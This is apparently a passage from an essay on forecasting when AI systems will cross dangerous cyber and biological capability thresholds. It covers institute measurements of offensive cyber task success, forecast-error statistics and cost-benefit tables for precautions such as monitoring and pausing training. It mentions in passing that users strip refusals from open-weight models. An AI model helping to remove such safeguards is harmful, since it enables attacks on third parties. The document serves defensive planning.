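Cybersecurity has a measure closer to a chess rating. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, applies METR's time horizon to tasks that involve finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates, for example, that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

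In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. The first rate multiplies the time horizon by 2.8 in a year, and the second by 5.9. The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5 months when any single model was left out. A separate team, Lyptus Research, also measured an acceleration, with a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 but 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

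Then Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 beat both of the institute's trends. Extrapolating seven months from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes gives about 29 minutes at the older growth rate and 45 at the newer one. In the spring of 2026, Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six longest tasks, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours. A single model is an unreliable starting point for a trend, but no reasonable alternative would explain a gap this large.

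Nobody can say how large the jump was, because the tests had too few hard tasks. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and few experts have timed themselves on the six longest. The institute also allows only 2.5 million tokens per attempt, to keep results comparable over the years. When it lifts this limit, the models succeed so often that it cannot calculate a time horizon. It allows up to 100 million tokens in other experiments and thinks even more would help.

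The UK AI Security Institute also tests whether models can attack two simulated company networks from start to finish. A later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts on one network and three of ten on the other, which no model had solved before. Someone tracking only new model names would have missed this improvement. Both networks are easier targets than they sound, because the attacker starts with access and the institute had not yet added active defenders.

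Such results would have seemed remote two years earlier. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that AI models succeeded on just over 10% of apprentice-level cyber tasks in early 2024 and about 50% by the time the report was published. The institute warns that these trends do not show when AI will reach any particular threshold. Within months of the report's publication, OpenAI decided that Astra had reached such a threshold.

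### Where the chess method breaks down

A chess forecaster could estimate when a program would catch up with the champion by dividing the gap between their ratings by the program's yearly gain. The champion's strength barely changed, and anyone could read the result of each match the next day.

Forecasters have no agreed threshold for dangerous capabilities comparable to beating the world chess champion. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research in April and July 2026, and the one for new biological and chemical weapons in May. In July it decided that the research threshold would not count as crossed if automation greatly sped up AI progress but other factors slowed it by as much. The Edmonton chess poll had a similar ambiguity, between winning a game and winning a match, but it changed the date by only 15 months. The choice between definitions of automated research could move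 the date by years, or determine whether the threshold is ever crossed.

Outsiders also learn of results late. DeepMind kept AlphaGo's victory over Fan Hui secret for about three months, and AI companies also test models that the public doesn't know about. Anthropic's policy limits this delay by requiring the company to publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The delay can still exceed 30 days, because the period starts only when Anthropic makes that decision.

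Both problems make an unpleasant surprise more likely, as does incomplete elicitation. Chess 4.5 beat a class of players rated above it when its programmers moved it to a supercomputer. A language model can improve in the same way when users give it better tools or a larger token budget.

A passed test is less alarming than it looks, because a biological attack needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as answers. In chess, finding the right move was enough, because a person could move the piece. If a project has ten necessary steps and AI makes nine of them certain, a 5% chance of completing the tenth still leaves the whole project with a 5% chance of success.

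A chess program can misjudge one kind of position, such as the passed pawns in Robert Hyatt's example, and make up the points elsewhere. But if a biological attack takes ten steps, an AI's strength at nine does not make up for failure at the tenth. A list of what AI cannot yet do is therefore better evidence against imminent danger in biology than it was against a computer soon becoming chess champion. The list can still mislead, since an attacker might hire someone for the missing step or find a way around it.

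Cyberattacks resemble chess and Go more than laboratory work does. They take place inside computers, where a program can often check at once whether an attempt succeeded and can easily try again hundreds of times. In a laboratory, a failed attempt can use up days. Forecasters should therefore expect extra computation to bring dangerous cyber abilities sooner than dangerous laboratory skills, and the evidence so far supports this.

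Defenders can also improve, which Kasparov had little time to do. They can use the same models to find and repair flaws before attackers do, and companies can train models to refuse harmful requests. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to bypass its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. Experts in the 2025 biological survey estimated that if AI had raised the yearly risk to 1.25%, safeguards on the models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material would together bring it back to 0.4%. If such measures work, a forecast of disaster may fail because people acted on it, and no one will be able to score it like a forecast about a chess match.

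A company's safeguards apply only to its own models. Users of open-weight models can remove the refusals, and in 2025 the UK AI Security Institute found that these models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading ones in cyber ability. The institute has since measured smaller gaps, but it does not assume that open models will match the capability jumps of 2026 as quickly. If they do, defenders will have little more than half a year after a leading model crosses a capability threshold before anyone can run a similar model without safeguards.

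## Turning a forecast into a probability and a safety margin

A company that needs nine months to prepare safeguards can't do much with a forecast that a dangerous ability is "about 18 months away". It needs to know how likely the ability is to arrive within nine months, and what to do at that level of risk. A forecaster can work this out in six steps:

1. Choose a measure of the ability and the level that counts as crossing the threshold.
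2. Fit the past trend on a scale where equal steps mean equal improvement.
3. Use the same method to "forecast" past events, and see how large the errors are.
4. Make the interval around the new forecast at least as wide as those errors.
5. Add a separate chance that a new method or a jump in spending will change the trend.
6. Decide in advance what to do at each probability.

### Choosing a measure

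Chess forecasters had decades of ratings to work from. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) checked whether public data on 62 AI systems could support a forecast that links training computation to METR's time horizon. Only seven systems had figures for both, and none of them came out in 2026. The sample was incomplete but included many of the important models.

Tests also change over time. Costa compared seven models that METR had measured on both versions 1.0 and 1.1 of its time-horizon test, and found that a doubling on the old version corresponded to a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. A 16-fold rise on the old version would therefore appear as a 28-fold rise on the new one. A forecaster who combines the two records without correcting for this may mistake the change in the test for faster progress.

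One way around this is to combine many tests into a single scale. Ho and colleagues found that the leading models gained about 0.55 units a year on their scale, which would add 1.65 units between October 2025 and October 2028. They called this extrapolation naive because it ignores whatever drives the trend. A company also can't use it to work out how many units a model needs before it can help a beginner grow a virus.

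Experiments with people can measure that kind of help, but they take months, and new models arrive much faster. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) therefore proposes fitting a formula to experiments on older models, then using a new model's scores on public tests to predict how much it would help. Fitting the formula would take many experiments, and the experiment with 153 novices found no clear benefit from AI. Developers may also train their models to do well on the chosen tests. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that a measure loses its value once it becomes a target, and that test questions sometimes end up in the training data.

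### Testing the method on the past

The best example of steps 2 to 4 is a study by Farmer and Lafond (2015), *How predictable is technological progress?*, of the costs of 53 ordinary technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer. For each technology, they pretended to be in a past year, projected the cost forward from the previous five yearly changes, and compared the projection with the actual cost. They made 6,391 such forecasts, up to 20 years ahead.

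They used the logarithm of the cost, so that a steady percentage fall becomes a straight line. In their simplest model, the cost changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock, and the shocks add up. The average squared error of a forecast is then

K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (t + t²/m)

K is the typical size of a yearly shock, m is the number of past changes the forecaster used, and t is the number of years ahead. In the last bracket, the t term accounts for accumulated shocks, and the t²/m term accounts for misjudging the slope of the trend. With five past changes, the typical error is about 1.5K one year ahead, 4.5K five years ahead and 7.7K ten years ahead. With 20 past changes, the five-year error falls to 2.6K.

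The formula described the real errors well once Farmer and Lafond allowed part of each shock to carry over into the next year. They also found that faster-improving technologies had larger shocks. Forecasts of AI need wide intervals because AI improves very quickly and most of its measures have short histories.

Forecasters often set the width of a prediction interval by how closely the trend line fits past data, which usually makes the interval too narrow. Testing forecasts on past cases avoids this, because the errors then include times when the trend changed. But Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear power, that showed no significant improvement over their whole history. A forecaster halfway through that history couldn't have known which ones to drop, so real forecasts would probably have done somewhat worse than those in their test.

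Getting the same date from two methods is less reassuring than it seems. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on time with forecasts based on total production so far. In the vast majority of cases, both were wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount.

### How long forecasters had to wait

Too few models have crossed dangerous thresholds for a test like this, but the chess and Go forecasts give a rough idea of how large the errors can be. The ratio of the actual wait to the forecast wait is 1 for a perfect forecast, less than 1 if the event came early and more than 1 if it came late.

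| Forecast | Forecast wait | Actual wait | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell on chess, 1958 | 10 years | 39 years | 3.9 |
| Edmonton median on chess, 1989 | 11 years | 8 years | 0.7 |
| Feng-hsiung Hsu on Go, 2007 | 10 years | 9 years | 0.9 |
| Rémi Coulom on Go, 2014 | 10 years | about 1.6 years | about 0.2 |

The natural logarithms of these ratios have a standard deviation of about 1.3. Logarithms are suitable here because the error is then the same size whether an event takes twice as long as forecast or half as long.

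The four cases are not a fair sample. People remember the forecasts by Simon and Newell and by Coulom partly because they were so far off. Even if the four were a random sample, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 4.9. The cases show that waits can be about four times as long as forecast, or a sixth as long, but not how often errors that large occur.

### An example with nine months to prepare

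Suppose a company starts work today on safeguards that will take nine months. Its median forecast is that a model will cross the threshold in 18 months. A common assumption is that waiting times are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. If the standard deviation of the logarithm, or the spread, is 0.7, the wait has about a two-thirds chance of being between nine and 36 months.

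The chance that the threshold comes before the safeguards is

Φ(ln(9/18) / spread)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With a spread of 0.7, the number in the brackets is −0.99, and 16% of the curve lies below that.

| Median forecast | Spread | Range with a two-thirds chance | Chance the threshold comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 0.7 | 9 to 36 months | 16% |
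| 18 months | 1.2 | 5 to 60 months | 28% |
| 9 months | 0.7 | 4.5 to 18 months | 50% |

The second row uses a spread slightly smaller than that of the four famous forecasts. The last row shows the risk if the forecaster misjudged the trend and the median should have been nine months. In that case, the risk is 50% whatever the spread.

Step 5 allows for that kind of mistake. Forecasters have been badly wrong about spending as well as methods. Hadshar compares forecasts from the 2022 forecasting tournament with the figures Epoch AI used in a model of AI progress. Superforecasters expected spending on AI training to grow by 6% to 11% a year and experts expected 6% to 20%, while Epoch AI's range was 34% to 91%. Over five years, growth of 10% a year multiplies spending by 1.6, and growth of 60% a year by more than ten.

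The company might give the current trend a 60% chance of continuing. It might put 20% on progress at twice the speed, with a median of nine months, and 20% on progress at half the speed, with a median of 36. Keeping the spread at 0.7, the chance that the threshold comes first is

0.6 × 16% + 0.2 × 50% + 0.2 × 2% ≈ 20%

The fast and slow cases are equally likely, but they don't cancel out, because the fast case raises the risk from 16% to 50%, while the slow case can only lower it to 2%.

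The company can also turn the calculation around and ask how early it must start. This table shows how far away the median forecast should still be when work on nine-month safeguards begins:

| Acceptable chance of being late | Spread 0.7 | Spread 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 14 months | 20 months |
| 10% | 22 months | 42 months |
| 5% | 28 months | 65 months |

The safety margin is the part of each figure beyond nine months. For a 10% risk, the margin is 13 months with the smaller spread and 33 months with the larger one, so uncertainty about the date can matter more than how long the safeguards take to build.

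### When a precaution is worth its cost

If a loss L has probability p, the average loss from doing nothing is p × L. A precaution that prevents the loss costs C whether or not the loss would have happened, so it is worth taking when p is greater than C/L.

In the example, suppose that crossing the threshold without safeguards would cause $1 billion of damage. The company considers three temporary precautions, each added to the ones above it:

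| Precaution | Cost | Further damage it prevents | Worth taking above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor users more closely | $10 million | $200 million | 5% |
| Limit access to new models | $100 million | $500 million | 20% |
| Stop training more capable models | $135 million | $300 million | 45% |

At 16% the company should only add monitoring. At 28% it should also limit access, although the median forecast is still 18 months. At 50% it should take all three precautions.

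The same arithmetic gives the cost of delaying the safeguards themselves. Starting a month later raises the company's chance of being late from 16% to 20%. Without the other precautions, that adds about $40 million to the expected damage, so waiting makes sense only if it saves more than that.

The company should write down this table before it makes the forecast. Otherwise, people who don't want to stop training will have a reason to argue that the probability is really 40%. Developers' frameworks mostly tie their duties to what a model can already do, but a company can tie duties to a probability in the same way.

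The loss is the hardest number to choose. Most of the damage from a biological or cyber attack would fall on people outside the company. If the company counts only a tenth of the damage as its own loss, even the monitoring isn't worth its cost until the risk reaches 50%. If the possible loss is a pandemic, the rule can justify an expensive precaution at a probability of 0.1%, but nobody has a track record good enough to tell 0.1% from 1%.

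### Early dates, false alarms and trends that end

Recent forecasts of AI test scores have mostly been too low, but that doesn't justify making every predicted date earlier. Halving all the waits in the table of ratios would have clearly improved only Coulom's forecast. It would have moved Simon and Newell's 1958 forecast of a computer champion, already much too early, to 1963. Hsu's good forecast would have become a poor one, and the Edmonton median would have been about as wrong in the other direction.

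A forecaster who knows the cause of a recent error can still correct for it. Todd writes that his forecasts improved after he stopped averaging the old and new trends and began to treat test scores on a logarithmic scale. But he now thinks his median forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 could prove too high. Moving a predicted date earlier only protects against underestimating progress, while widening the interval also protects against overestimating it.

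Acting on modest probabilities also means frequent false alarms. If the company limits access whenever the risk is just above 20%, and its probabilities are well calibrated, the precaution will prove unnecessary about four times out of five. Those decisions were reasonable, but customers and staff will mostly see expensive false alarms. If they then comply so half-heartedly that the precaution prevents only half as much damage, it is worth taking only when the risk is above 40%. A company can protect its credibility by publishing the probability along with the precaution, and by starting with measures it can easily reverse.

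Trends end, and extrapolation can't show when. Farmer and Lafond found that breaks in the trend were not large or common enough to make their forecasts useless, though they left out technologies that showed no clear improvement. The slow case in the company's calculation allows for a slowdown. Someone who is sure progress is about to stop can give that case 80% instead of 20%, and the other two 10% each. The chance that the threshold comes first is then still about 9%, which is enough to justify the monitoring.

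### Forecasts and early-warning tests

A company could test its models often and act when they come close to the threshold, instead of forecasting years ahead. Short-range forecasts are more accurate, and a test can reveal a jump that no trend predicted. But the warning has to come early enough for the company to act on it.

Suppose an ability doubles every four months. The company tests for it every two months and needs another month to analyse the results, so it may learn three months late that a model has passed the warning level. To get nine months' notice, it must set that level where it expects the ability to be 12 months before the threshold, which is three doublings below it, or one-eighth of the threshold. If progress then becomes twice as fast, the ability will go from the warning level to the threshold in six months instead of 12, and the company may get only three months' notice.

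The warning level therefore depends on a forecast of how fast the ability will grow. Tests also can't replace forecasts for work that takes years, such as building secure data centres. They are most useful for correcting a forecast after the company has acted on it. In the example, suppose tests after six months show progress exactly on trend, so the median is now 12 months away. If the company started its safeguards at the beginning, it needs three more months and has a 2% chance of being late, compared with nine months and a 34% chance if it waited for the test results.

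### AI systems as forecasters

Making all these estimates by hand is slow, and AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on standard questions. Their progress was itself forecast with an interval. Superforecasters still led AI models by 0.017 Brier points on ForecastBench when the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* extended the trend and predicted that the models would catch up in November 2026. Its 95% interval ran from January 2026 to November 2027. In July 2026 the institute announced that several systems had probably caught up, four months before the central date and inside the interval.

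One weakness of the comparison is that the superforecasters last answered questions for it in 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that they worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, whereas superforecasters normally do better in teams. It also notes that the forecasts of an older model, GPT-4.5, almost perfectly matched the prediction-market prices it was shown. Dominus (2026) checked 527 forecasters on ForecastBench and found that none, including the superforecasters, reliably beat the market prices they received. Copying the market may therefore be enough to match the superforecasters on these questions.

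Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by giving people and AI systems the same new questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The gap was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. On a yes-or-no question, 20 points means the professionals gave the actual outcome a probability about 22% higher than the bots did, for example 61% instead of 50%. The professionals still took the top four places when everyone competed individually.

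Most of these questions are answered within months, and the answers don't depend on what the person asking decides to do. A company planning safeguards needs conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a serious attack if it releases a model now or in three months. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems and found them significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Researchers expect steady improvement but don't know how good the systems are now.

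Even a good conditional forecast may not show what a decision would cause. Companies may delay the release of the models that look most dangerous, so attacks could be more common after delays even if delays prevent some of them. To study this, the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and replay the game from there many times.

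AI systems seem to share people's difficulty in forecasting AI. According to Alexander, in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium problem that year. OpenAI published a solution to one in September, and in November a mathematician working with Claude proved another, the Riemann hypothesis.

Broader evidence suggests that AI models are poor at forecasting science. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) built questions from 4,760 scientific advances and tested six models on results published after their training data ended. GPT-5.4 correctly picked the method behind an advance from four options 79% of the time. But when the models had to say whether a described advance would happen by a given date, none was right more than 53% of the time, while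 always answering "no" would have been right 57% of the time.

The models also dated the advances too late, by an average of 9.5 months for GPT-5.4 and 36 months for the older GPT-4o. Part of this error comes from the choice of questions. The models were asked to date only advances that had appeared by March 2026, so the set leaves out those that scientists expected by then but didn't achieve. Even a well-calibrated forecaster would seem too pessimistic on such a set. The yes-or-no questions don't have this flaw because they include altered claims that did not come true.

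AI forecasters could still make the procedure much faster. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting firm, estimates that a language model can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. He also argues that a single probability is of little use to decision-makers, who need to know why an event is likely and what would change that. An AI system could recalculate the company's 20% under dozens of assumptions about spending, methods and how long safeguards take, and show which of them would move the risk across a threshold in the company's table.
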